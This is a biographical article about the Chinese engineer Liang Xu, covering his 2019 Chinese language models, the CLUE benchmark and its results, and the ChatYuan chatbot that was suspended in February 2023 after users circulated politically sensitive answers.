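# Liang Xu, founder of the Chinese AI benchmarks CLUE and SuperCLUE

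## Who Liang Xu is, and the Chinese models he released in 2019

Liang Xu (徐亮) is a Chinese language-technology engineer who launched two public tests of how well AI models handle Chinese. CLUE came out in 2020, and SuperCLUE has ranked large language models since 2023. In between, he founded a start-up, Yuanyu Intelligence, whose chatbot ChatYuan went offline within days of its release in February 2023. The CLUE benchmark organisation on the code-sharing site GitHub now hosts CLUE, SuperCLUE and SuperCLUE's safety test. Earlier, in 2019, Xu released a large collection of Chinese text and three families of Chinese language models for free through his personal GitHub account, "brightmart".

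### Benchmarks, leaderboards and pre-trained models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score. In 2019 the usual benchmark for English was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). When Facebook introduced its model RoBERTa that year, it reported a GLUE score of 88.5, which matched the previous leader and gave other developers a score to beat. Xu copied that announcement into the project page for his Chinese version, *RoBERTa for Chinese, TensorFlow & PyTorch* (2019).

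A pre-trained model is a language model that has learned from a large body of text before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Google's BERT, from 2018, was the model that others followed. During training, software hides some of the words in each passage and the model learns to fill them in. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words. A developer then downloads the model and trains it a little further on a specific task, such as matching a customer's question to a stored answer. In *albert_zh* (2019), Xu reported that pre-training raised one small model's score on a question-matching test by 14 points.

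The first stage is the expensive one, so it matters who releases the resulting model for free, and in which language. In 2019, Chinese developers already had a Chinese BERT from Google, ERNIE from Baidu, and several more models from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech company iFLYTEK. But American laboratories kept publishing improved designs, not always with a Chinese version. In August 2019, Yiming Cui and colleagues at the joint laboratory built a Chinese version of one such design, XLNet. They wrote in their FAQ, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that they did not know why XLNet's inventors had not made a Chinese model, and that the inventors had no duty to make one.

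Text was harder to obtain. Cui's group would not publish its training data for copyright reasons. In March 2020, Xu, Xuanwei Zhang and Qianqian Dong wrote in *CLUECorpus2020* (2020) that Chinese still lacked an open corpus (a body of text for training) large enough for pre-training, while English had one of 750 GB. English also had better tests. In *CLUE* (2020), Xu, Hu and colleagues credited the English benchmarks GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE with helping a broad range of research and applications, and built a Chinese counterpart.

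### Which Liang Xu

The computer-science bibliography dblp distinguishes eleven researchers called Liang Xu. It lists the founder of CLUE and SuperCLUE as *Liang Xu 0011*, with "CLUE Team, Shenzhen, China" as his only affiliation and eleven publications from 2019 to 2021.

Nine of the eleven papers clearly belong together. They include the CLUE paper and have recurring co-authors, most often Xuanwei Zhang. Of the other two, one, from the CCKS conference in 2019, is about discovering newly emerging entities from web sources, and the other, from the NLPCC conference in 2020, is about detecting similar mobile applications. Meng Wang co-wrote both, but Liang Xu is the only name they share with the other nine. They may well be by a different Liang Xu, so they can't be used to establish where this one studied or worked.

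The best evidence of Xu's employment is 徐 (2019), an announcement of his Chinese ALBERT models that circulated on Chinese technology sites. Its byline gives his name as 徐亮 and his job as algorithm expert at 实在智能 (Intelligence Indeed), and the text links to the brightmart repository, which connects him to that GitHub account. In English, he asked people to cite the text collection under "Bright Xu" and the ALBERT models under "Bright Liang Xu". Neither dblp nor his project pages list his education or any job before 2019.

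### The NLP Chinese Corpus

Xu's first release of the year was text, not a model. NLP stands for natural language processing, the field's name for getting computers to work with human language. The project page, of which a copy survives in Ecosyste.ms' *Large Scale Chinese Corpus for NLP*, offers five datasets for download:

- about 1.04 million Chinese Wikipedia articles, from a snapshot of 7 February 2019 (1.6 GB)
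- 2.5 million news articles from 2014 to 2016 (9 GB)
- 1.5 million encyclopedia-style questions and answers (1 GB)
- 4.1 million answers from online question-and-answer communities (3.7 GB)
- 5.2 million pairs of matching English and Chinese sentences (1.1 GB)

That comes to a little over 16 GB. Xu deposited version 1.0 with the research archive Zenodo in September 2019, which gave academics a permanent reference to cite. He also handled the risk of publishing other people's writing differently from Cui's group. He put the files online, invited anyone who had a problem with the data to contact him, and promised to deal with it within a week.

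The collection supplied at least part of the training text for the models that followed. The script that prepares training text for roberta_zh reads files named after the news dataset. Xu put the full training text for his models at 30 GB, nearly twice what he had shared, so outsiders could download the models freely but could not rebuild them from the public corpus alone. His release plan for roberta_zh included the 30 GB in ready-to-train form, with the date "to be decided".

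### roberta_zh and xlnet_zh

The roberta_zh models followed in September, with versions of 24, 12 and 6 layers planned for 8 September. A layer is one stage of processing in the network, and models with more layers are generally more capable but slower. Facebook's RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but trains on more text, for longer and in larger batches, and drops a side task in which BERT had to judge whether one passage followed another. Xu called his models RoBERTa only in the sense that they followed the main ideas of Facebook's paper, and he listed the ideas he had used.

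He trained the model on nearly 300 million sentences, about 10 billion Chinese characters, from news, community discussions and encyclopedias. Training took 200,000 steps with about 8,000 examples in each, or some 1.6 billion examples in total, many of them repeats. The original RoBERTa picks new words to hide each time it trains on a passage. Xu's script approximated this by making five copies of every passage with different words hidden in each.

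He also added whole-word masking, a technique that other Chinese teams were already using and that matters more in Chinese than in English. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and BERT's software treats each character as a separate unit, so the word for "model", 模型, is two units. If the training software hides only 模, the model can often predict it from 型 and learns little about the sentence. Whole-word masking first splits the text into words and then hides both characters together. This made the task so much harder that training had trouble converging with 15% of the text hidden, BERT's usual rate, so Xu cut the rate to 10%.

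Xu credited Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that gave researchers access to the company's specialised AI processors, with providing the computing power for both roberta_zh and albert_zh. The large roberta_zh model took 24 hours on a cluster of 32 machines, and he estimated that it would have taken a month on a single machine. Without that help, one engineer probably could not have produced three families of models in about six weeks. Cui's group also had a grant from the programme.

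On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the large roberta_zh model got 79.9% right, against 77.8% for BERT and 78.6% for ERNIE. That is a real gain, though Xu noted that he had run the model only twice. His reading comprehension figures, which he took from another developer's project, are less reliable. In one table, two different models have identical scores to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The other two tables compare Xu's large model with the smaller "base" size of the Harbin–iFLYTEK RoBERTa. Xu's model scores higher on both measures of the DRCD test. On the CJRC test, it gets slightly more answers exactly right but scores lower on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

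Xu opened the repository for xlnet_zh on 10 September 2019 and, according to Ecosyste.ms, last changed it three days later. Carnegie Mellon University and Google Brain had introduced XLNet that June. XLNet has the model predict the words of a passage in a shuffled order instead of hiding words. If the order for a four-word passage is third, second, fourth, first, the model must predict the third word without seeing any others, the second from the third, the fourth from those two, and the first from the other three. Over many shuffles, it learns to use context from both sides.

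Xu's version had 24 layers and over 300 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and trained for two days on the same text as roberta_zh. In *XLNet for Chinese, TensorFlow & PyTorch*, he warned that he had not fully tested the model and that it might do very well on some tasks and terribly on others. He reported poor early results on LCQMC, the question-matching test, but gave no score. He asked users to send in their own results. The model may have done poorly because it trained on fewer passages. Its 200,000 steps of 512 passages each come to about 100 million passages, a sixteenth of roberta_zh's total, although each passage could be twice as long.

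### albert_zh

Xu worked fastest on ALBERT, Google's smaller version of BERT. In his announcement, he pointed out that Google's paper was only a week old. His log records working code on 28 September 2019, and he had released the first two Chinese models by 2 October. The grant again explains much of the speed, since the base model took only six hours to train on Google's machines. As before, he used 30 GB of text with more than 10 billion characters, but he cut it into longer passages and drew 350 million training examples from it, compared with 250 million for roberta_zh.

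ALBERT is Google's design, and Xu's contribution was to train it in Chinese and distribute it. The design departs from BERT in three ways, of which two save parameters. The first concerns the embedding table, where the model stores a row of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. Xu worked through the sum for the largest version, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 and an internal width of 4,096. If every word has a row as wide as the network, the table needs

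30,000 × 4,096 = 122,880,000 parameters.

ALBERT gives each word a short row of 128 numbers instead, and adds one shared table that stretches any short row to full width:

30,000 × 128 + 128 × 4,096 = 3,840,000 + 524,288 = 4,364,288 parameters.

The embedding part shrinks about 28-fold, but the table then has only 128 numbers to represent each word before the rest of the network processes it in context.

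The other saving comes from using one set of parameters for all the layers, whereas BERT has a separate set for each. Xu's 12-layer base model had 12 million parameters, about a tenth of BERT's count. This saves storage and memory but little time, because the text still has to pass through every layer. The third change is to the training exercise, in which ALBERT is trained to predict whether two consecutive passages are in the right order. BERT's exercise was too easy, because a model could often succeed by detecting that two passages were about different topics.

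On 15 October Xu added a size that had not been in his release plan, albert_tiny_zh. The file takes up 16 MB, a twenty-fifth of BERT's, and by his measurements the model trains and runs ten times faster. It scored 85.4% on LCQMC, which asks whether two everyday Chinese sentences mean the same thing, against 86.9% for BERT. For a company that has to match thousands of customer questions a minute on ordinary hardware, giving up 1.5 points for a tenfold speed-up is an easy trade. The test-set scores that Xu published in *albert_zh* put the tiny model in context:

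| Model | LCQMC, % correct | XNLI, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 | 77.8 |
| ERNIE | 87.2 | 78.6 |
| roberta_zh large | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| albert_zh tiny | 85.4 | no score |
| albert_zh base | 86.3 | 77.1 |
| albert_zh large | 87.1 | 77.5 |
| albert_zh xlarge | 87.7 | no score |

Xu had weak evidence for announcing the xlarge model as the best yet on LCQMC. He had run it only once, and on the development set, which researchers use for checks along the way, it scored 87.3%, below the 88.7% of his smaller "large" model. Most LCQMC scores in his table are within a point or so of each other, and only BERT's has a second figure, 86.4, which is apparently an average over repeated runs. Cui's group ran every model ten times and published both the best and the average score because a single run can be misleading. Scores differ more on XNLI, where both ALBERT sizes that Xu tested fall slightly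 short of BERT and well short of roberta_zh. The largest version, xxlarge, which he expected to be the strongest and had scheduled for 7 October, was still listed with question marks instead of scores in mid-October.

Developers still took an interest. The awesome.facts.dev entry *roberta_zh* lists about 3,000 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) for that project and 7,881 for another brightmart repository, a set of text classification methods. The struggling xlnet_zh had 230. Stars are a poor measure of use. Xu's pages also did not settle which model was best for which job, because the scores came from a few tests, each run once or twice, and some came from other people's projects. For fuller comparisons, he referred readers of the albert_zh page to ChineseGLUE, a collection of Chinese datasets and baseline scores named after the English benchmark GLUE.

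## CLUE, the Chinese language benchmark of 2020

ChineseGLUE gave developers a shared set of tests to replace the handful that Xu and others had been running on their own models. Synced's *ChineseGLUE* (2019), a news article of 30 October, describes the group behind the benchmark as researchers and enthusiasts, including graduates of Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities. The group had assembled nine public datasets, a leaderboard, starter code and about 10 GB of text, and hoped to expand the text to 100 GB by the end of 2020.

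Neither Synced nor the later CLUE paper names a founder. The best evidence that Xu led the project is his place in the author lists. He is the first of the CLUE paper's 32 authors, who sign as "CLUE team". According to dblp, he is also first author of four of the group's other datasets and benchmarks, and nobody else is first author of more than one. His 2019 collection also made up most of the text that the project first offered for training.

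The project had its new name by January 2020, when Xu and eight co-authors released a dataset called CLUENER2020. A copy of the spring 2020 project page on Ecosyste.ms still uses both names. It lists a contact address and benefits for members, which suggests that the group was recruiting openly. Xu and colleagues called CLUE "entirely community-driven". They asked Chinese researchers to propose tasks and accepted some of the proposals, but the project also hired students to write one dataset. Xu and colleagues thanked several companies for support, including Alibaba Cloud and Intelligence Indeed, where Xu had worked in 2019.

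### The nine tasks

Xu and colleagues published the benchmark at the COLING conference in December 2020. It kept only two of ChineseGLUE's original datasets, TNEWS and CMRC 2018. The team wanted tasks that were varied, useful, and hard but solvable, and that tested features of Chinese such as its four-character idioms. They chose seven from the datasets they had collected and created two more, CLUEWSC2020 and CSL. The scores below are percentages, and the "best model" is the one of the nine tested that scored highest on that task.

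| Task | Type | What the model has to do | Best model | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | single text | sort a news headline into one of 15 categories | 59.5 | 71.0 | 11.5 |
| IFLYTEK | single text | sort an app description into one of 119 categories | 63.0 | 66.0 | 3.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | single text | decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 81.4 | 98.0 | 16.6 |
| AFQMC | pair | decide whether two customer questions mean the same | 76.6 | 81.0 | 4.5 |
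| CSL | pair | decide whether all the keywords given for an abstract are genuine | 83.6 | 84.0 | 0.4 |
| OCNLI | pair | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 78.2 | 90.3 | 12.1 |
| CMRC 2018 | reading | copy the exact answer out of a Wikipedia passage | 76.6 | 92.4 | 15.8 |
| ChID | reading | pick the missing idiom from ten | 85.4 | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| C3 | reading | answer a multiple-choice question about a dialogue or text | 73.3 | 96.0 | 22.7 |

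C3, which has the largest gap, takes its questions from language exams. In one of them, a man says that from the seventh row they should be able to see the subtitles. A woman agrees and adds that they should set their phones to vibrate. The task is to choose where they most likely are: a library, a stadium, a cinema or a train station. The software pairs the dialogue with each option, the model scores each pair, and the option with the highest score is its answer. A person can easily combine the clues and infer that they are in a cinema, but the dialogue never mentions one. Rows of seats would also fit a stadium, and silent phones would fit a library, so a model that only looks for associated words can easily go wrong.

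Before testing a model on a task, the CLUE team trained it on that task's own examples, from about 1,200 for CLUEWSC2020 to 577,000 for ChID. The team did this three times per model and reported the scores of the version that did best on the development set. Outside developers could upload their models' answers to a website that scored them automatically. The team marked a score as "certified" only if the model was open-source and the team could reproduce the result.

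### Why the text had to be Chinese from the start

The spring 2020 version included a task called CMNLI, which the team built from the English dataset MNLI and from XNLI, whose Chinese sentences are translations. For the final benchmark, the team replaced CMNLI with OCNLI. The first sentence of each OCNLI pair comes from Chinese news, government documents, fiction, television or telephone calls, and university students in language subjects wrote the second. The change left much less training data, 50,000 pairs instead of nearly 392,000. But translated sentences tend to keep the subject matter and phrasing of the original, so a model can do well on them without being tested on much that is particular to Chinese.

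"CLUE: A Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation Benchmark" also examines whether techniques developed for English work in Chinese. Its example is XLNet-mid, a Chinese XLNet that divides text into units with SentencePiece, a common tool for English. On CMRC 2018, which requires models to copy exact answers out of passages, XLNet-mid got 66.5% right, against 69.7% for Google's original Chinese BERT, although BERT had trained on less than a tenth as much text. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that SentencePiece caused the lower score. It does show that a newer English design could do worse than an older one in Chinese, which English benchmarks would not have shown.

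Linguists also wrote a separate diagnostic set of 514 sentence pairs to find out what kinds of meaning the models got wrong. It covers nine phenomena, including negation, comparison and common sense, and uses the same three answers as OCNLI. The best of three models got 61.5% right. One pair reads "Xiaohong is sad" and "Xiaohong is ugly". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but two of the three models answered that it did. The words for "sad" (难过) and "ugly" (难看) share their first character, and the CLUE team suspected that the models were relying on overlapping characters, a shortcut that other researchers had already found in English models.

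### The 2020 scores

The nine models included Xu's albert_tiny_zh and four from Yiming Cui's laboratory. Cui also co-wrote the paper, so some of its authors were evaluating their own models. One of Cui's models, RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, came first with an average score of 74.9, compared with 85.1 for people. Models did better if they were larger, were trained on more text, or used whole-word masking.

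The winner's average lead of 2.4 points over the runner-up, ALBERT-xxlarge, was fragile because nearly all of it came from CLUEWSC2020, which has just 290 test questions. Without that task, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points. Seven of the nine models scored between 61% and 64% on CLUEWSC2020, a yes-or-no test, and the tiny ALBERT did as well as BERT. Most of the models probably learned little from the task's small training set beyond which answer was more common.

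The tiny model fell far behind on reading tasks. It chose the right idiom 43.5% of the time, against 82% for BERT, and the authors concluded that small models have serious trouble with tasks that need a broader understanding of a text. That seems right for idioms, but the tiny model's C3 score is puzzling. The paper gives 31.9%, while the spring project page had given 50.3% for a model of the same name on a test set of the same size. The authors attributed the low score to the model's size and did not mention the earlier one.

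The human scores are rough as well. For five of the tasks, three people practised on 30 to 50 examples, discussed their mistakes, and answered 100 test questions. The team used their majority answers to calculate the human score. On IFLYTEK, the three people scored 54%, 80% and 50%, and their majority answers scored 66%. On TNEWS, the majority answers were right only 71% of the time, because a headline about a technology company's profits could belong under technology or finance and the dataset accepts only one label.

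The team had also made those two datasets harder by removing easy examples. It split each dataset into four parts, trained albert_tiny_zh on three, and used it to find the easy examples in the fourth. This spread out the models' scores, but it probably also left a larger share of ambiguous headlines.

### Who did what

Xu and colleagues did not list who did what, but related papers give some indication. Hai Hu, the second author, brought a background in linguistics. He led the OCNLI paper, held a dissertation fellowship at Indiana University in 2020–2021, and lists CLUE, OCNLI and FewCLUE among the resources he helped develop on his web page *Grants & Datasets*. Kyle Richardson was second author of OCNLI and had already worked with Hu on testing how English models draw inferences.

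Xuanwei Zhang, Xu's most frequent co-author, worked on the training corpus and nearly everything else the group published in these two years. Lu Li co-authored the papers on CLUE, CLUENER2020, OCNLI and the small-model contest, but their author lists don't show which parts of the work were Li's.

Zhenzhong Lan, who listed a Westlake University address, was the corresponding author, whom readers contact about a paper. Lan was also first author of the paper on Google's ALBERT, one of the models CLUE tested. About a year after Xu released his Chinese ALBERT, he and Lan were publishing together on CLUE, a volunteer project that had started with other people's datasets.

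### Follow-up datasets and Yuan 1.0

The group released related datasets before and after the main paper:

- CLUENER2020 (January 2020) tests whether a model can find and classify names in text. The team left this kind of task out of CLUE because researchers do not usually count it as language understanding.
- CLUECorpus2020 (March 2020) supplied 100 GB of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and so met the target for the end of the year nine months early. With two other collections, the total reached 214 GB.
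- OCNLI (October 2020) also appeared as a paper of its own, and the authors described its annotators as agreeing with each other about as often as those of the English MNLI.
- The contest on small models was Task 1 of the shared tasks at the NLPCC 2020 conference, according to the GitHub profile of DukeEnglish, which features the project.
- FewCLUE (July 2021) tests few-shot learning, in which a model has to pick up a task from a handful of examples instead of thousands. The group also ran it as a contest at NLPCC 2021.
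- DataCLUE (November 2021) turned the usual contest around. Its subject is "data-centric" work, where developers try to improve the training data and leave the model alone.

In October 2021 Xu and Zhang were also the last two of eleven authors on the paper for Yuan 1.0, a large language model from the Chinese server maker Inspur. The paper's title mentions the model's few-shot learning, the subject of the benchmark both men had released three months earlier. They may have joined to help with testing, but the author list does not give their roles. Yuan 1.0 was Xu's first credit on a large language model, the year before he founded his own company to build them.

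### Models pass the human score

CLUE's leaderboard later ranked models by their average on six of the tasks, leaving out reading comprehension. Fuxi AI Lab, part of the games company NetEase, reported an average of 84.7 for its model YuYan-10b, just above the human average of 84.1. Tencent's HunYuan-NLP 1T scored 83.6. The lab gave no date for these scores. In the 2020 paper, RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large had averaged 73.3 on the same six tasks. The CLUE team had since revised two of them, so the 11-point gain is approximate.

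YuYan-10b had not overtaken people across the board:

| Task | YuYan-10b | HunYuan-NLP 1T | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFQMC | 86.5 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| TNEWS (revised) | 74.0 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| IFLYTEK | 68.0 | 67.5 | 80.3 |
| OCNLI | 86.3 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| CLUEWSC2020 (revised) | 95.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| CSL | 97.6 | 96.2 | 84.0 |
| Average | 84.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 |

YuYan-10b beat humans overall only because of CSL, the keyword task. Without CSL, it would average 82.1, two points below the human score. CSL is a weak test of whether a machine understands Chinese as well as a person does, because the human annotators struggled with technical terms from fields they didn't know. The team had also made the false keywords with a formula that picks out a document's distinctive words, and a model with 20,000 training examples could learn what such keywords look like.

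The human score for IFLYTEK had also changed, from 66 in the 2020 paper to 80.3 here. With the old figure, the human average would be 81.7, and HunYuan-NLP 1T would have passed it as well. Whether a model counted as better than people therefore depended on how well a few annotators had sorted apps into 119 categories.

By either figure, the benchmark had little left to measure. The two models were about a point apart, and much of the remaining room for improvement was in IFLYTEK, where even careful people disagree. Xu and colleagues had expected something like this in 2020, noting that models had already reached human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE. They said that when the same happened in Chinese, CLUE should add newer tasks or new kinds of evaluation, such as scoring a model relative to its size.

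People kept using CLUE all the same. Xu and colleagues' paper has 209 citations in the Scopus index, and the CLUE benchmark organisation on GitHub has grown to 52 repositories, of which the original has the most stars, about 4,200. But CLUE could not score a reply that a model wrote itself, because in all nine tasks the model picks from a fixed set of answers or copies one out of a passage. Adding harder tasks of the same kind would therefore not have been enough to test the chatbots that came next. Xu addressed this with SuperCLUE in 2023, after building a chatbot of his own.

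## ChatYuan, the chatbot taken offline in 2023

Xu founded Yuanyu Intelligence (元语智能) in Hangzhou in 2022 and launched ChatYuan in early 2023, within three months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. *Can China develop a ChatGPT rival?*, a February 2023 South China Morning Post article reprinted by Communications Today, calls him the company's founder and names no partners.

The article doesn't mention CLUE, and Xu's name is common. The models are better evidence that this is the same man. Alibaba Cloud's *快速使用*, a quick-start guide for developers, names 元语智能 as ChatYuan's maker and ClueAI as the account that publishes it. ClueAI also published ChatYuan's predecessor, PromptCLUE, which Ecosyste.ms' *PromptCLUE* credits to Xuanwei Zhang and Liang Xu. The two had worked together on most of the CLUE papers. The project pages for both models include an image file named "brightmart.jpeg", after Xu's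 GitHub account.

The two organisations also shared data and people. According to Ecosyste.ms' *pCLUE*, the CLUE community opened a repository for a matching training set on 30 September 2022, the day after PromptCLUE's repository appeared. Kangkang Zhao (赵康康), a co-author of SuperCLUE, edited ChatYuan's files in March 2023. Another contributor, who uses the name XueHang on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is probably Hang Xue, who co-wrote the SC-Safety paper with Xu.

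### From PromptCLUE to ChatYuan

PromptCLUE, a model from September 2022, could write its own answers, unlike the models that CLUE tested in 2020. It follows Google's T5 design, in which the model reads every task as text and writes its answer as text. In one sample prompt, the model has to pick the intent behind "book me a room in Pudong, Shanghai, for Sunday" from eight options, including alarm clock, hotel and weather. It writes "hotel". A user can change the options or ask for a summary without retraining the model.

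Zhang and Xu trained PromptCLUE on hundreds of gigabytes of Chinese text for a million steps. It processed 1.5 trillion tokens (characters, words or pieces of words), many of them more than once. They also trained it on about 100 million examples from hundreds of tasks. Some tasks had far more data than others, so they mixed tasks within each batch and capped how much any one could contribute, to keep the model from learning mostly the largest tasks.

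The model came in two sizes, with 220 million and 770 million parameters. The larger one did better on all 13 types of task for which both have scores. It correctly worked out what a pronoun refers to 64% of the time, against 30% for the smaller one. The project page reports overall averages of 70.6 for the larger model and 63.5 for the smaller, but its figures for those 13 types average 64.8 and 56.6, and it does not explain the difference. The averages are also hard to interpret because they combine the percentage of correct answers with a measure of how closely the model's wording matches a reference text.

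The sample outputs show a risk of letting a model write freely. Given only a headline about an explosion at a Russian gas pipeline, PromptCLUE produced a report in the style of the state news agency Xinhua, with a reporter's name and a death toll of at least 20, neither of which was in the headline.

To turn this model into a chatbot, ClueAI trained the larger version further on hundreds of millions of pairs of prompts and replies, according to PromptLayer's *ChatYuan-large-v1*. The user's request goes after the word "user", and the prompt ends with the bot's name, 小元 ("Little Yuan"), so the model naturally continues with a reply. In the example in Microsoft's *clueai-chatyuan-large-v1*, the user asks for a note to a manager requesting three days off with Covid.

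Further training doesn't change a model's size, so the ChatYuan that anyone could download had about 770 million parameters. Xu told the South China Morning Post that the online service used models with more than 10 billion, so results from the downloadable model are a poor guide to what users of the service saw. He also said he planned a version with more than 100 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, had 175 billion.

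### Launch and suspension

Sources agree that the service went offline in the week of 6 February 2023, but not on the day or on when it had started:

- 17 January: ClueAI uploaded a version of the open model to Hugging Face, according to the change log for ClueAI's *ChatYuan-large-v1-paddle* (2023).
- January, no day given: Yuanyu launched ChatYuan as a mini-app, a small program that runs inside Tencent's messaging service WeChat. This is the South China Morning Post's account.
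- 3 February: both Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) and Taiwan News give this as the launch date.
- 6 February: ChatYuan went offline, if Taiwan News is right that it lasted three days.
- 9 February: a suspension notice appeared, according to Global Voices, which counts six days.
- 13 February: a Hong Kong outlet expected the service to return on this date, Taiwan News reported. Global Voices, writing a day later, mentioned a promise to restore the service soon but no return.

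The January launch date is more likely, because the newspaper had interviewed Xu and the open model was already public by the middle of that month. The company may have begun promoting the service more widely on 3 February. The end date of 9 February is better supported, since Global Voices links it to the notice itself. If these dates are right, ChatYuan was available for more than a week, longer than either count.

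By then users were circulating screenshots of its answers. Asked about Ukraine, ChatYuan called Russia's invasion a war of aggression, a term the Chinese government does not use for it. Asked about the economy, it listed weak growth, too little investment, a severe property bubble, pollution and pressure on jobs, and concluded that the outlook was not optimistic. The Chinese text that Global Voices reproduces lists the property bubble twice. Such repetition is common in language models, and it suggests that ChatYuan was stringing together familiar criticisms rather than analyzing the economy.

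ChatYuan had a filter. When China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, asked for its opinion of Xi Jinping, it replied that the question contained prohibited terms. But a screenshot in Taiwan News shows it praising Xi as a great leader and a reformist. The company may have added his name to the filter between the two tests, or the wording of the questions may have differed.

The filter evidently checked questions for particular words. That would stop a question containing a banned name, but "economy" is an ordinary word, and the objectionable part was ChatYuan's answer. One user took a slogan from the protests against China's Covid controls, "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to freedom", and asked ChatYuan what to say yes to instead. It answered "virus". A list of banned words would do little to stop such a reply, because "virus" is harmless on its own.

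### Why it went offline

The notice cited "suspected violation of laws and regulations", as translated in TheLowDown's *The strange demise of China ChatGPT's competitor*. Taiwan News and Global Voices translate the phrase slightly differently, and none of the three identifies the law. A later notice gave "system maintenance" as the reason. Yuanyu at first declined to comment to the press, but Xu soon gave interviews.

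According to the South China Morning Post, the suspension came after authorities said that products like ChatYuan needed closer scrutiny of their content. Xu said that China was different from other countries and that "we need more layers of filtering and processing in terms of text review." He promised to bring in human moderators.

Al Jazeera's *China wants AI to rival ChatGPT. Censorship makes that tricky* reports that Yuanyu's lead developer, whom it does not name, insisted to The Washington Post that technical errors were the only reason the chatbot was taken offline. The developer was probably Xu, since Asia Business Daily's *Between Technological Competition and Information Censorship... AI Chatbot Dilemma Facing China* names him as the ChatYuan developer who spoke to the Post. If so, he gave two different explanations within a few weeks. He may have considered a leaky filter a technical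 error, but Al Jazeera presents the remark as a denial that the chatbot's answers were to blame.

His account to the South China Morning Post is more believable, because it was more awkward for his company to give and the remedy he proposed fits the fault users had found.

It is still unclear whether the screenshots caused the suspension. According to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by ThePrint, dozens of WeChat mini-apps claimed to offer ChatGPT at the time, and Tencent suspended several under pressure from regulators, whether or not they really used it. Freedom House wrote that around 10 February, links to ways of reaching ChatGPT also reportedly disappeared from search results on WeChat and on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. ChatYuan ran on WeChat and advertised itself as a Chinese answer to ChatGPT, so Tencent could have removed it along with the others even if nobody had asked it about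 Ukraine. The authorities' reported comment was also about such products in general. ChatYuan's answers probably made matters worse, but some users' joke that China banned it for telling the truth about the economy is too simple an explanation.

### Xu on ChatGPT, open source and Ernie Bot

In the same interview, Xu said that ChatYuan could meet up to 70% of users' needs, while ChatGPT could complete 90% of the tasks people gave it. The article doesn't explain how he got these figures, so they are best read as a founder's estimate. He was unusually frank for a founder promoting his product as a Chinese first.

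Xu said training a Chinese chatbot was difficult partly because China's open-source community, the developers who share tools and models, was smaller and less developed than the West's. ChatGPT, he said, had drawn on a long line of shared work. His own projects support this point, since PromptCLUE, like his 2019 models, used an American design. The article also blames restrictions on online discussion, which limit the text available for training, but it does not attribute that point to Xu.

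Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the newspaper that OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to avoid sensitive political and religious topics, and that he expected Chinese companies to use similar methods. Xu's experience suggested a harder problem than this comparison implies. He had to satisfy the authorities, while OpenAI could decide for itself which topics to avoid and how strictly, and a failure would not ordinarily take its product offline.

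Xu was pessimistic about larger companies too. Baidu, which runs China's biggest search engine, planned to launch a chatbot called Ernie Bot in March. According to the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, Xu told the Washington Post that even if Baidu launched it on schedule, it would very likely be suspended soon afterwards. The quote is second-hand, so his exact words may have been different.

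The prediction was wrong. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to invited testers on 16 March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, after regulators approved it, and was still releasing new versions in 2026. But it had the problem Xu described. When the news agency AFP tried the public version, the chatbot gave state-approved answers to questions on taboo subjects and sometimes refused to process them, as Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023) reports.

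Xu was therefore right about how much filtering a Chinese chatbot would need but underestimated Baidu's ability to provide it. Baidu had already released an image generator that blocked politically sensitive subjects, and it tested Ernie Bot with a limited group for five months before opening it to everyone. A start-up less than two years old did not have that experience and probably did not have the money to wait. Xu's forecast was more accurate for companies like his own. In late March, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that smaller Chinese chatbots had gone offline almost immediately, some because of censorship and others because too many people tried to use them.

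### Version 2 and ChatYuan-7B

ClueAI continued work on the models after the suspension. It uploaded version 2 of the open model on 23 March 2023, six weeks after the notice, according to the change log for its *ChatYuan-large-v2* (2023). Alibaba Cloud's guide lists the new features as conversation in English as well as Chinese, basic computer code, tables, better arithmetic and longer texts. The model had also learned to refuse some dangerous or harmful questions. The guide doesn't specify whether these included political ones, but unlike a list of banned words, this kind of training can enable a model to respond to a question's meaning.

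For version 2, ClueAI kept the technical approach of the first version but improved the training's example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chain of thought. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's replies, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Chain-of-thought training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Version 2 was small enough to run on a home computer or even a phone. With each parameter compressed to half a byte, it needed only about 400 MB.

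ChatYuan-7B, which ClueAI last updated on 15 June 2023, was a bigger change. It started from LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta, rather than from PromptCLUE. Featherless' *ChatYuan 7B* describes three stages of further training: 50 billion tokens of Chinese text, then instructions for hundreds of sets of tasks, then millions of examples based on human feedback.

LLaMA's licence did not allow ClueAI to distribute the complete model, so it released only the differences between its own parameters and Meta's. If a parameter was 0.52 in LLaMA and 0.55 in ChatYuan, the file contained 0.03. Users had to obtain LLaMA themselves and add the two together, and ClueAI's *ChatYuan-7B* includes a script that does this. In February Yuanyu had promoted ChatYuan as home-grown Chinese AI, but four months later its newest model depended on an American one. The new model was also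 smaller than the online service had been, and much smaller than the 100-billion-parameter version Xu had planned.

It is unclear what became of the company. Alibaba Cloud offered version 2 to developers on its own platform as a paid building block or test model, and ClueAI was still editing that model's page on 24 July 2023. In May, three months after the suspension, Xu had launched SuperCLUE to rank other companies' chatbots.

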